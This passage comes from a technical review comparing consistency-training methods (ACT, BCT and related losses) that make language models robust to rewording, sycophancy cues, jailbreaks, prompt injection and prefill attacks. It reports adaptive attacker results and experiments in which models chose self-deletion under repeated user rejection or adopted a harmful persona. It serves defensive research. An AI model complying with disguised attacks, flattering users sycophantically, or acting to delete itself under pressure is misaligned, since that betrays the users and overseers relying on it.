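The case for negatives is stronger when prompts are similar but need different answers. Suppose the frozen targets for the Australia and Austria questions are 1 apart, and the reworded version of each starts at a distance of 10 from its target. If training moves both reworded prompts to the midpoint between the targets, the squared error for each falls by 99.75%, from 100 to 0.25, but the model can no longer distinguish the two countries. A matching loss gives very little weight to the remaining difference between the targets, even though the answer depends on it, while a contrastive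 loss with the Austria question as a negative would weight it heavily.

This benefit depends on choosing the negatives well. A low temperature makes hard negatives useful, but it also increases the harm from false negatives, which are examples used as negatives even though they mean the same as the original prompt. Suppose the batch in the earlier example also contains the user question "Which city is Australia's capital?", again with a similarity of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.05, this false negative raises the loss from 0.055 to 0.72 and receives about 95% of the total push, so training would mostly drive two paraphrases apart. At a temperature of 0.5, it would receive 43% of the push.

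CoIN avoids most false negatives by requiring the two prompts in a negative pair to have different answers. This works for datasets with fixed labels, but it gives up one of the main advantages of hidden-state losses, that they need only prompts. For open-ended requests, such as help with a letter, two good replies to the same request differ in wording, so different answers wouldn't show that the requests differ.

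The requirement also reduces the available training data. In the comparison by Sadrieh and Štefánik, CoIN needed at least three templates per dataset with exactly the same expected answer, which ruled out 10 of the 48 training datasets. This doesn't seem to have put CoIN at a disadvantage, because shuffled training with the same restriction did about as well as shuffled training on all the data.

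A contrastive loss also needs more hidden states at once. ACT can store its targets in advance and run only the variant prompt in each step. Sadrieh's version of CoIN processes each original together with its positive and two negatives. In larger batches, each example can serve as a negative for the others, but all their hidden states must then be available together.

Wang and colleagues solved a similar memory problem by going through the batch twice. The first pass collects the hidden states without computing gradients. The second computes gradients for a few examples at a time and treats the stored states of the others as constants. Each pair comes up twice, once for each example's gradient, so the total gradient is the same as if the whole batch had been in memory. A contrastive loss could use the same method, with an additional pass through the model.

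For reworded prompts, it therefore makes sense to start with a matching loss and a frozen target, and to measure whether near neighbours, such as the Australia and Austria questions, keep distinct hidden states. If those states start to merge, adding a few of these neighbours as negatives would help separate them, with less risk of false negatives than using every other prompt in the batch.

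## Weighting the loss and protecting the model's other abilities

Hidden states have large norms, so the squared distance between two of them can be large. If a residual-stream state has a norm of 200 and the variant's state misses its target by 10% of that, the distance is 20 and the squared error is 400. Cross-entropy, the usual loss on answer tokens, is often around 1, so an unweighted sum of the two would be almost entirely alignment loss. A weight of 0.0001 reduces the alignment term to 0.04.

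The imbalance is larger still in the gradients, which are what the optimiser uses. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the hidden state has length 2 × 20 = 40. If the cross-entropy's gradient at the same state has length 0.05, the alignment loss pulls 800 times as hard. With the weight of 0.0001 its pull is 0.004, about a twelfth of the cross-entropy's. The balance also shifts as training goes on. Once the gap has shrunk from 20 to 2, the alignment gradient is a tenth of what it was, so a weight that suits the start of training may be too weak later. (CoIN recomputes its weight from the ratio of its two losses, which partly avoids this.)

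Gradient clipping doesn't fix an imbalance between the alignment and task losses, because it scales the whole gradient by one factor. It prevents very large steps by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length, usually 1. If the alignment part has length 800 and the task part has length 1, clipping divides both by about 800, and the task still has almost no influence on the step.

When the alignment loss is the only loss, its weight matters much less, because Adam-family optimisers mostly cancel out a constant factor in the loss. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how much the model changes.

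### The same weight in three formulas

The main ACT studies used these settings:

| Study | Coordinates | Layers and positions | Loss weight | Learning rate | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Summed | Averaged | 0.0001 | Tuned, values not given | None reported |
| Shah and colleagues | Summed | Summed | 1 | 0.0001, or 0.00005 in two runs | 1.0 |
| Africa and Mani | Averaged | Averaged | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |

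Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates. If the loss covers six tokens with a squared error of 400 at each token in each layer, the first formula gives 0.04, the second gives 400 × 36 × 6 = 86,400, and the third gives about 0.00001. The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of about nine billion, although they describe the same mismatch.

Averaging divides the error by the vector's width, so a weight of 0.0001 on the summed error is equivalent here to about 0.41 on the averaged error. Gautam and colleagues write their ACT loss with a factor of $1/D$ but don't define $D$, which is presumably the width. These comparisons use the published formulas, and the code may differ.

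The two groups also give different reasons for the weight. Irpan and colleagues say that 0.0001 did well across model sizes, and that even small activation gradients can change behaviour a lot. Africa and Mani say the weight prevents numerical overflow, because activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. That explanation is odd, because the square of 300 is 90,000, which is too large for float16 but far below the limit of bfloat16, the format they name for their fine-tuning. A factor applied after the squaring also wouldn't prevent an overflow in the squaring.

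Shah and colleagues add their two loss terms without weights, which is probably less risky than it looks. The gradient is likely to exceed the clipping limit for much of training, and Adam then removes most of the remaining scale. Both terms are also squared errors on hidden states, so they have the same units. If the second term were a cross-entropy, it would need a weight to balance it against the first.

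### Terms that preserve ordinary behaviour

An alignment loss on jailbreaks or misleading questions doesn't constrain what the model does with a request for a recipe. Shah and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}
$$

The second loss pairs harmless prompts with themselves. The prompts come from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. For ACT, $\lambda$ is 1 in every run except prompt-injection training on GPT-OSS-20B, where it is 2.

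How much this term interferes with the training depends on whether the model can treat the two kinds of prompt differently. Suppose it can't, so that training shifts the hidden states of attack prompts and harmless prompts by the same amount $x$, while the attack prompts need a shift of $a$. The total is then $\|x-a\|^2+\lambda\|x\|^2$, which is smallest at

$$
x=\frac{a}{1+\lambda}
$$

The model makes half the required shift with $\lambda=1$ and a third with $\lambda=2$. If the model can distinguish the prompts, both terms can reach zero.

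Shah and colleagues report that the term recovers lost ability, especially for BCT, but they give no figures for training without it. They also leave unclear how many tokens the term covers. When a prompt is paired with itself, the shared suffix is the entire prompt, yet they describe applying the loss to the formatting tokens at the end. The difference matters if the loss is summed over tokens, because a harmless prompt with 60 matched tokens would count about ten times as much as an attack prompt with six. In either case, the term constrains only the hidden states on the prompt, so the reasoning and the answer can still change.

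A second approach adds a cross-entropy term on good answers. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model, this term prevented collapse. Gautam and colleagues added such a term with a weight of 0.1 when they used BCT against prefill attacks, training on refusal examples so that the model would not learn to comply with everything. In another experiment, they mixed 200 consistency examples with 200 Alpaca examples.

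The quality of those answers matters. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy data with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used answers generated by Gemini itself, accuracy fell only to 89.1%. A preservation term built on an old dataset could therefore cause the damage it is meant to prevent, and the original model's own answers are a safer target where they are good enough.

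### When preservation undoes the training

The third approach penalises drift in the model's output probabilities. Gautam and colleagues alternated AttCT with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on general instruction data:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{current}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)
$$

They introduced it because early AttCT models wrote incoherent text. The cause turned out to be an unrelated bug, and after fixing it they tested whether the penalty was still useful. It made things worse on all three measures of sycophancy for Gemma 3 4B:

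| Interleaving ratio | BRR on MMLU | BRR on held-out cues | Sycophancy on Anthropic's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.517 | 0.436 | 90.4% |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.102 | 83.6% |
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.279 | 89.0% |

The untrained figures in the last two columns come from their main experiment on the same model. At a ratio of 10, the reduction in BRR on MMLU fell from 99% to 56%.

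Gautam and colleagues conclude that general data interferes with the attention signal. At the high ratio, a simpler explanation may be that AttCT got less training. They don't define the ratio, but if it means ten penalty steps for each AttCT step and the total number of steps stayed the same, AttCT got only an eleventh of its usual steps. Less training can't explain the result at 0.1, where AttCT would have kept about 90% of its steps and BRR on held-out cues still rose more than fourfold.

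The penalty pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, which was sycophantic. If the instruction data contains prompts where users express opinions, the penalty may preserve some of that sycophancy directly. Removing such prompts from the preservation data is an obvious next test. The ablation shows the penalty's downside, but it gives no accuracy or coherence scores, so we can't tell whether the penalty protected either.

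There is less reason to expect a conflict with reworded prompts, since training teaches the model to treat the variant the same way it should keep treating the reference phrasing. Including the reference phrasings in the preservation set would also stop the drift seen in the one-weight example.

### Why adding ACT to BCT changed almost nothing

ACT trains on the prompt and BCT on the response, so it seems natural to use both. Irpan and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with wrapped jailbreak prompts, using the settings that had worked best for each method alone. The scores are averages over two test sets for each column:

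| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The model trained with both ACT and BCT is indistinguishable from the one trained with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues guess that BCT's gradient dominated, because ACT's best weight was so small, and suggest that balancing the two losses better might help.

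Their optimiser makes this guess more convincing. They used AdamW, which divides the gradient by its typical size, so the weight of 0.0001 largely cancels out when ACT is the only loss. When BCT is added, it mostly determines the size of the combined gradient. If BCT's gradient for some parameter is 1 and ACT's weighted gradient is 0.01, ACT accounts for about 1% of the step, whereas alone it would have produced a step of normal size. A weight tuned on ACT alone is therefore almost useless for choosing the weight to use with BCT.

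But a larger weight might not help. BCT alone already stopped most of the jailbreaks that ACT stops, and the two methods may also push the model's activations in different directions. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between the two prompts' activations, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Gautam and colleagues compared the average shifts that the methods produce in the same model. In layer 13, BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to those of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT. At the feed-forward output in layer 28, it pointed partly the opposite way, with cosine similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. They also report negative results from alternating the methods and from running them one after another.

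Combining MLPCT with BCT worked against prefill attacks, but MLPCT served only as a preservation term. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.4% on MMLU before training, 58.6% after training with BCT alone and 59.2% with the combination. These differences are too small to show that adding MLPCT helped.

A proper test would measure the length of each loss's gradient separately and try several ratios of the two lengths, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The published results include no such test for ACT and BCT.

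### What the training costs

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT tended to have few side effects. Shah and colleagues found a consistent loss of accuracy. The table gives MMLU scores before and after training:

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy** | | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
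| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| **Shah and colleagues, jailbreaks** | | | |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |

On average, ACT lowered scores by 0.3 points in the first group and 5.0 in the second. BCT raised them by 0.4 points in the first and lowered them by 1.7 in the second.

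The choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Gautam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with ACT to reduce sycophancy, and its MMLU score fell from 74.0% to 73.7%. Across their five models, no score changed by more than 0.6 points after ACT.

The training task is a more likely cause. Sycophancy training used multiple-choice questions, the same format as MMLU, and Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT may prepare a model to answer them, whereas jailbreak training teaches refusal. Their BCT results fit this explanation for one model: Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.1% after sycophancy training but 85.4% after jailbreak training. But the two Gemma 3 models' scores did not fall after either kind of training, and there are no corresponding figures for ACT.

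The two groups also chose their final models differently. Irpan and colleagues picked settings by a combined score on validation data, half of which measured helpfulness, which tended to rule out settings that damaged the model. Shah and colleagues used a procedure that favours robustness over accuracy. They picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on ten harmful requests, which doesn't measure general ability. They trained for up to 70 passes over a small dataset, and for ACT they looked for the largest LoRA change that didn't destabilise the model's text.

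Shah and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Training that makes a model reason for longer can therefore lower its score even if it hasn't lost any knowledge. They don't report how often this happened.

Where the loss is applied may also matter, because the formatting tokens that ACT changed also come at the end of an ordinary exam question. When the learned shift was strong enough to make the original Qwen3 8B refuse almost all jailbreaks, it also made the model refuse 21% of harmless prompts, so it could affect performance on MMLU questions too.

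ACT can do less damage to a model's other abilities than BCT. In the prompt-injection runs of Shah and colleagues, ACT lowered MMLU scores by 3.6 points on average and BCT lowered them by 6.5, mainly because BCT took Phi-4-reasoning from 75.9% to 58.1%. The same model's accuracy on a set of ordinary classification tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7% with BCT and to 66.8% with ACT. Shah and colleagues had found BCT settings that did less damage, but those gave weaker protection against adaptive attacks.

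MMLU can also completely miss a drop in how many harmless requests a model answers. After jailbreak training with ACT, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 81.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest set, down from 89.5%. The set has only 86 questions, so the drop is about seven answers. On WildJailbreak, the share fell from 98.1% to 95.2% with ACT and to 73.1% with BCT. But ACT stopped far fewer jailbreaks than BCT, so a fair comparison would measure how many harmless requests the model answers under each method at equal robustness.

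Gautam and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that their methods preserve ability in every setting. After training on long conversations with repeated rejections, Gemma 3 27B's MMLU score fell from 78.6% to 74.9% with ACT, 74.3% with AttCT and 74.5% with MLPCT. These losses are 3.7 to 4.3 points, but they describe them as no more than 3. A control model trained only on Alpaca answers fell to 74.8%, so at least some of the loss may come from fine-tuning in general. They report no such control for the nine-point drop after ACT on prefill attacks.

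Their results on refusals are even harder to interpret. One table gives the rate at which the model refused harmful requests as 0.49 before the same rejection training and 0.87 after BCT, but the main text describes the same two numbers as the rate of successful attacks. The hidden-state methods scored between 0.34 and 0.39, which is a loss of safety if the numbers are refusal rates and an improvement if they are attack success rates.

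### What to log during training

Activation distance should fall, but the weighted loss tracks it poorly. A better measure is the squared error divided by the squared length of the target, computed separately for each layer. In the opening example this ratio is 400/40,000, or 1%, regardless of the model's width or the loss weight. It should be measured on pairs outside the training set, because if distance falls on training pairs but not on new rewordings, the model has probably learned the particular phrasings.

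It also helps to log the norm of each loss's gradient before clipping, and how often clipping applies. Logging these would have revealed directly whether BCT's gradient was overwhelming ACT's. If the alignment gradient is hundreds of times larger than the others, the preservation terms have almost no effect, whatever their weights.

The task loss, measured on ordinary text or on correct answers, usually gives an earlier warning than accuracy because it changes before the model's top answer does. A rise in task loss while activation distance is still falling suggests the alignment weight or the learning rate is too high. Training can also fail while the curves stay smooth, as it did in the conversations with repeated rejections, so someone should read samples of the model's text.

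Measuring accuracy on ordinary prompts requires a large enough test. With 1,000 questions and a score near 75%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about two points, so a five-point loss would stand out but a two-point loss wouldn't. Comparing the models question by question on the same test reduces the noise. For reasoning models, the log should also include the share of responses that finish and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, since either can change the score even if the model hasn't lost knowledge.

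The last measurement to track is the distance between prompts that should stay different. Suppose the two phrasings of the Australia question start 10 apart, and the Australia and Austria questions start 12 apart. If these distances become 3 and 11, training has removed much of the effect of wording and kept the countries separate. If they become 3 and 3.2, the alignment loss is just as low, but the model barely distinguishes the two countries. Pairs that differ in one decisive word, such as a name, a number or "not", are the most sensitive test.

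Similar warning signs can appear in a model's outputs. Gautam and colleagues used MLPCT to train a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model not to adopt the identity of a historical figure when a prompt lists facts about that person. After training, a judge's average score for the model's answers to ethical questions was exactly 60 out of 100 for each of 20 benign figures, including Mozart and Rosa Parks. Before training, the scores had ranged from 65 to 100. The model was meant to ignore the biographies, but the identical, lower scores suggest that it had settled on a stock reply, which the 200 Alpaca examples in the training data had not prevented.

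## Robustness gained, compared with training on outputs

When a user suggests a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, ACT and BCT are about equally good at keeping the model from choosing it. Irpan and colleagues trained five models on wrapped pairs of this kind. On average, the models avoided the suggested option 67.0% of the time before training, 77.3% after ACT and 76.9% after BCT, and the two methods were within three points of each other on every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and gained less than one point from ACT (86.7%) and about three points from BCT (89.2%).

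The choice of output-level method also matters. The same team tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model's reply to the clean prompt more likely and its reply to the wrapped prompt less likely. DPO beat both ACT and BCT on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, scoring 72.0%, but on Gemini it lowered the score from 86.0% to 73.0%.

Gautam and colleagues also used wrapped pairs with suggested answers, but found that ACT worked much better than BCT. Averaged over five models, ACT cut the biased reasoning rate on held-out cues to 4% of its starting value, while BCT cut it only to 78%. Their BCT barely worked on some models. On Gemma 3 4B, it lowered the rate only from 0.436 to 0.418, whereas BCT in the earlier study raised the rate at which the same model avoided suggestions from 62.1% to 74.0%.

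Too little training is a likely reason. Gautam and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ in their ablations of MLPCT and AttCT, and may have used it for BCT too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used rates 33 to 167 times higher for BCT with LoRA matrices of the same rank. If BCT was undertrained, the comparison shows that ACT needs less training, but not that it achieves more in the end.

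Neither method reduced sycophancy much on matters of opinion. On Anthropic's model-written questions, which include politics and philosophy, the average sycophancy rate fell from 90% to 80% with ACT and to 78% with BCT. Most of BCT's drop came from Gemma 3 27B, where the rate halved. The rate fell by at most five points on the other four models.

### Harmful requests in disguise

BCT protected against jailbreaks much better than ACT when Irpan and colleagues trained on wrapped jailbreak pairs. Averaged over two test sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of disguised harmful requests after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, though it answered more harmless requests after ACT.

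The gap depended on the model. On ClearHarm, one of the two test sets, the share of successful jailbreaks was:

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

ACT removed 69% and 81% of the successful jailbreaks on the two Gemma 2 models, but only 18–26% on the three newer models. The researchers speculate that ACT teaches a model to detect harmful prompts with few false alarms but many misses. No more aggressive setting seems to have been available, because ACT struggled to reduce jailbreaks across the settings they tried for Gemini. BCT had milder settings that refused fewer harmless requests but also stopped fewer jailbreaks.

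Shah and colleagues found the reverse on reasoning models. Their pairs were closer to true rewordings, because the disguised request shared no text with the plain one. The static test used about 100 fixed prompts. In the adaptive test, a separate attacker model trained against each defended model, and the attacker succeeded on a request if any of 40 attempts worked.

| Model | Static: before | Static: ACT | Static: BCT | Adaptive: before | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT |
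|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |

The paper describes ACT's remaining failure rate on the static test as uniformly lower than BCT's, but BCT's was slightly lower on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B. The static difference is clearly larger than sampling error only on the two Qwen3 models. The adaptive results are stronger evidence for ACT, which led on four models and tied on the fifth. However, each adaptive result comes from a separately trained attacker, so some of the variation could reflect how well that attacker's training went.

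### What could explain the reversal

One possible explanation is the amount of data. Shah and colleagues had about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, while Irpan and colleagues had 830 to 1,330. BCT may need more examples than that. In Imran and colleagues' tuning runs on suggested answers, BCT significantly reduced bias only with at least 2,000 examples. ACT supplies a target for the hidden state at every layer, so the model may learn more from each pair.

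Shah and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments, which used 500 wrapped pairs, partly support this. With more examples, BCT caught up with ACT on the static tests. On Qwen3 8B, the average attack success rate on each of three benchmarks was below 3% after ACT and at most 4% after BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did clearly better: on the benchmark where the two differed most, the rate was 4.4% after BCT and 29.6% after ACT.

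ACT still did better against adaptive attackers. The attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 59.3% of Qwen3 8B's test examples after ACT and on 94.4% after BCT. ACT also did better on Qwen3 1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on Phi-4, and neither protected Gemma 4 E4B, where the attacker succeeded on more than 96% of examples. A shortage of pairs therefore can't be the whole explanation. Neither can the difference between wrapped and reworded pairs, because ACT held up better under adaptive attack on both kinds.

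A second possible explanation is reasoning, which was switched off for Gemini in the earlier study. BCT trains a reasoning model to give a safe answer after a safe chain of reasoning, so an attack that changes the reasoning may also change the answer. ACT trains the states just before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured compliance. The ACT versions still refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT versions of most of the five models complied with many of the requests. When the researchers let the ACT version of Qwen3 8B continue the supplied reasoning, it wrote another 342 tokens on average before changing course, and refused in 95% of cases.

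They conclude that ACT fixes the decision to refuse before the reasoning begins. But the LoRA matrices remain active while the model reads the supplied reasoning and writes its answer, so the refusal could also come from how the matrices change the processing of those later tokens. Switching the matrices off at the end of the prompt, while keeping the hidden states already computed for it, would distinguish these two explanations.

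This result also seems to conflict with ACT's failure against prefill attacks in the experiments of Gautam and colleagues, but the training pairs explain the difference. Their pairs differed only after the matched tokens, which gave ACT no training signal, whereas these pairs differed in the request itself. A hidden-state loss can evidently protect against text inserted after the prompt, provided that the prompts in each training pair differ.

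Shah and colleagues also gave robustness more weight than Irpan and colleagues did when choosing final models, which may have helped ACT. They measured side effects with MMLU, so their comparison doesn't show whether ACT kept its advantage on harmless requests that look suspicious. Varying the number of pairs would test the first explanation. Applying both methods to the same model with the same pairs, with reasoning on and then off, would test the second directly.

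### Failures on long conversations and personas

Hidden-state losses did badly when the unwanted behaviour developed over a whole conversation, as in the tests by Gautam and colleagues where a user rejects every answer. The table shows, for Gemma 3 27B, the share of replies at turn 20 that a judge model rated as highly distressed, and the share of conversations in which the model used an option to delete itself:

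| Training | Distress, user prompts | Distress, maths puzzles | Self-deletion, user prompts | Self-deletion, maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordinary instructions only | 78.4% | 46.7% | 18% | 9% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% | 45% | 39% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% | 37% | 43% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% | 32% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The paper reports that all three hidden-state methods raised distress on both kinds of prompt and matched or exceeded the original rate of self-deletion, but its figures only partly support this. ACT slightly lowered distress on the puzzles at turn 20, although its average over all turns rose, and five of the six self-deletion rates fell. On user prompts, training on ordinary instructions alone raised distress by 16 points, so fine-tuning in general may account for over half of the rise. The hidden-state methods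 still failed at the task, while BCT, which trained the model on calm replies, almost eliminated the behaviour.

In the persona experiment, the clean prompt was the question without the facts about a historical or fictional figure. The researchers used facts about Hitler for training in all four methods, then tested a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 24 harmful and 20 benign figures. The judge scored answers to two ethical questions from 0 to 100.

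| Training | Adopts harmful identity | Score, harmful figures | Adopts benign identity | Score, benign figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |

MLPCT had too broad an effect, lowering the average score on benign figures from 90 to 60. BCT appears to avoid this drop, but it also stopped the model from adopting any benign identity, which would be a fault in an application where users ask it to play Mozart. BCT scored exactly 100 for every figure, so it may also have produced a stock reply, though one that the judge rated higher.

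Training on outputs can overgeneralise as well. Gautam and colleagues gave the models trained on repeated rejection a different persona test, which used five harmful figures and put the biographical facts after the question. BCT lowered the average ethics score from 77.8 to 48.0, while the hidden-state methods left it between 76.4 and 80.8. Training on ordinary instructions lowered it to 67.8, so about a third of BCT's drop may be a general effect of fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training the model to respond calmly to pushback also taught it to cooperate when the prompt asked it to play a role.

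### Equal answers from unequal hidden states

When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT made the model's answers agree but moved the hidden states behind them further apart. ACT kept the hidden states close together, yet the two methods made the model about equally resistant to suggestions.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers and the rest of the model uses only their sum. The clean prompt's state is (3, 1), which sums to 4. The wrapped prompt's state is (0, 2), which sums to 2 and gives a wrong answer. Changing the wrapped state to (0, 4) corrects the answer but raises the squared distance between the two states from 10 to 18. An output loss would then be zero, but ACT would keep moving the state toward (3, 1), with no further effect on the answer.

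Hidden states have much less freedom to differ at the very end of the network. A model scores every possible next token by multiplying the rescaled final state by a matrix that usually has tens of thousands of rows or more, one per token, and only a few thousand columns. Barring special cases, two final states that give exactly the same probabilities for every token must therefore point in the same direction. Hidden states can still differ in earlier layers and at earlier positions. They can also differ at the end if the two prompts lead to the same answer with somewhat different probabilities.

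Gautam and colleagues measured similar average shifts for the three hidden-state methods, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, but a different one for BCT. When they added the shift from one hidden-state method to the untrained model, later layers changed in a similar way to the other two. The three methods therefore seem to share roughly the same direction in the residual stream.

The comparison with BCT has a weakness, because BCT hardly reduced sycophancy on Gemma 3 4B in the main results. If the same trained model was used here, the analysis compared three methods that worked with one that didn't, and a failed training run could easily produce a different direction. The evidence from Irpan and colleagues is more convincing on this point because their BCT training succeeded.

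Gautam and colleagues also report that a single linear map predicts the shift at the output of the feed-forward block from the shift at the output of attention. They fitted the map to 96 examples, but each shift has 2,560 coordinates, so a linear map could fit those examples closely even if no simple rule connected the two shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a much poorer fit, which is some evidence of a real pattern, though a test on new examples would be stronger evidence.

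Shah and colleagues' steering experiment on Qwen3 8B suggests that ACT's effect is close to a linear shift. Results were similar on Qwen3 1.7B. On Phi-4, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the steering direction had only a partial effect or worked mainly one way, so the linear description fits two of the five models well.

A fixed shift suits refusals better than paraphrases. Let $g_i=r_i-v_i$ be the gap between the reference state and the variant state in pair $i$, and let $\bar g$ be the average gap. If training can only add the same vector $b$ to every variant, the lowest possible squared error is

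$$
\min_b\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i+b-r_i\|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2
$$

The minimum is at $b=\bar g$. In jailbreak training every reference leads to a refusal, so the gaps may have a lot in common and one shift can remove much of the error. Ordinary questions can be reworded in many ways and need different answers, so their gaps are likely to vary more, and a fixed shift would remove only the part they share. ACT's success on disguised harmful requests is therefore encouraging for paraphrase invariance but far from a direct test of it.

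### Ordinary changes of wording

Research on ordinary wording changes has mostly tested other losses. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's September 2026 comparison, CoIN and PPCL did not reliably improve on plain training on several phrasings. A 2023 method from Sun and colleagues also trained models to treat differently phrased instructions alike. Its loss acts on output probabilities, so it belongs with the output-level methods, although later work sometimes describes it as aligning internal representations.

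In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested a loss on hidden states with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive. The altered instructions contained either typing errors or words replaced with similar ones, chosen to harm performance as much as possible. These pairs of original and altered instructions are closer to rewordings than to wrapped pairs, but the sentences keep their structure.

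Their alignment method trained LoRA matrices to reduce the cosine distance between the original and altered instructions at the model's middle layer, using 2,900 pairs. The main alternative was self-denoising, in which the model gets a few examples and a request to restore the instruction before using it. The score is the share of accuracy lost because of the alteration:

$$
\text{performance drop}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original}}
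$$

| Method | Drop, replaced words | Drop, typing errors | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | n/a |
| Hidden-state alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that self-denoising is far more effective than alignment. With fine-tuning, it did better than alignment on both typing errors and replaced words. Without fine-tuning, it did better only on typing errors, where it removed about 80% of the performance drop and alignment removed 31%. On replaced words, it removed 25% and alignment removed 35%. Language models are good at correcting spelling, but a rewording such as "Name Australia's capital city." contains no error to correct. Self-denoising might therefore help even less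 with true rewordings, which the researchers leave for future work.

The alignment method was also simple. It matched hidden states at a single layer, and its description includes neither a frozen target nor a term to preserve other behaviour. The study didn't include BCT or another method that trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, so it can't show whether matching hidden states is better than matching outputs.

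### Training against shifts in the hidden states

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) used hidden states to improve robustness to true rewordings without matching any pairs. They started with 100 user requests and ten paraphrases of each. In Llama 2 13B, the paraphrase that led to the worst reply tended to be far from the original request in the model's middle-layer hidden states. Across requests, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the loss in quality.

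They also found that the distance from the original to its worst paraphrase was larger than the average distance between two paraphrases. That comparison is less informative, because the original may be unlike all its paraphrases. The distance from the original to a typical paraphrase would have been a better baseline.

Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), adds a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states of a request as a stand-in for a difficult paraphrase. With the model fixed, an inner loop makes the vector as large as possible while limiting its effect on the training loss:

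$$
\max_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon
$$

$J_0$ is the ordinary loss on the desired reply, $J_\delta$ is the loss with the vector added, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted change. An outer loop then keeps the vector fixed and trains the model to give the desired reply despite it. The limit $\epsilon$ is meant to keep the shifted state equivalent in meaning to the original, since a real paraphrase shouldn't make the desired reply much less likely. But nothing guarantees that any sentence would produce that state.

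Fu and Barez compared LAP with training on written paraphrases and with a loss that matches the model's outputs across those paraphrases. Each score is the estimated percentage chance that a judge model picks the reply over GPT-4's reply to the original request. The worst score uses the lowest result among the phrasings of each request.

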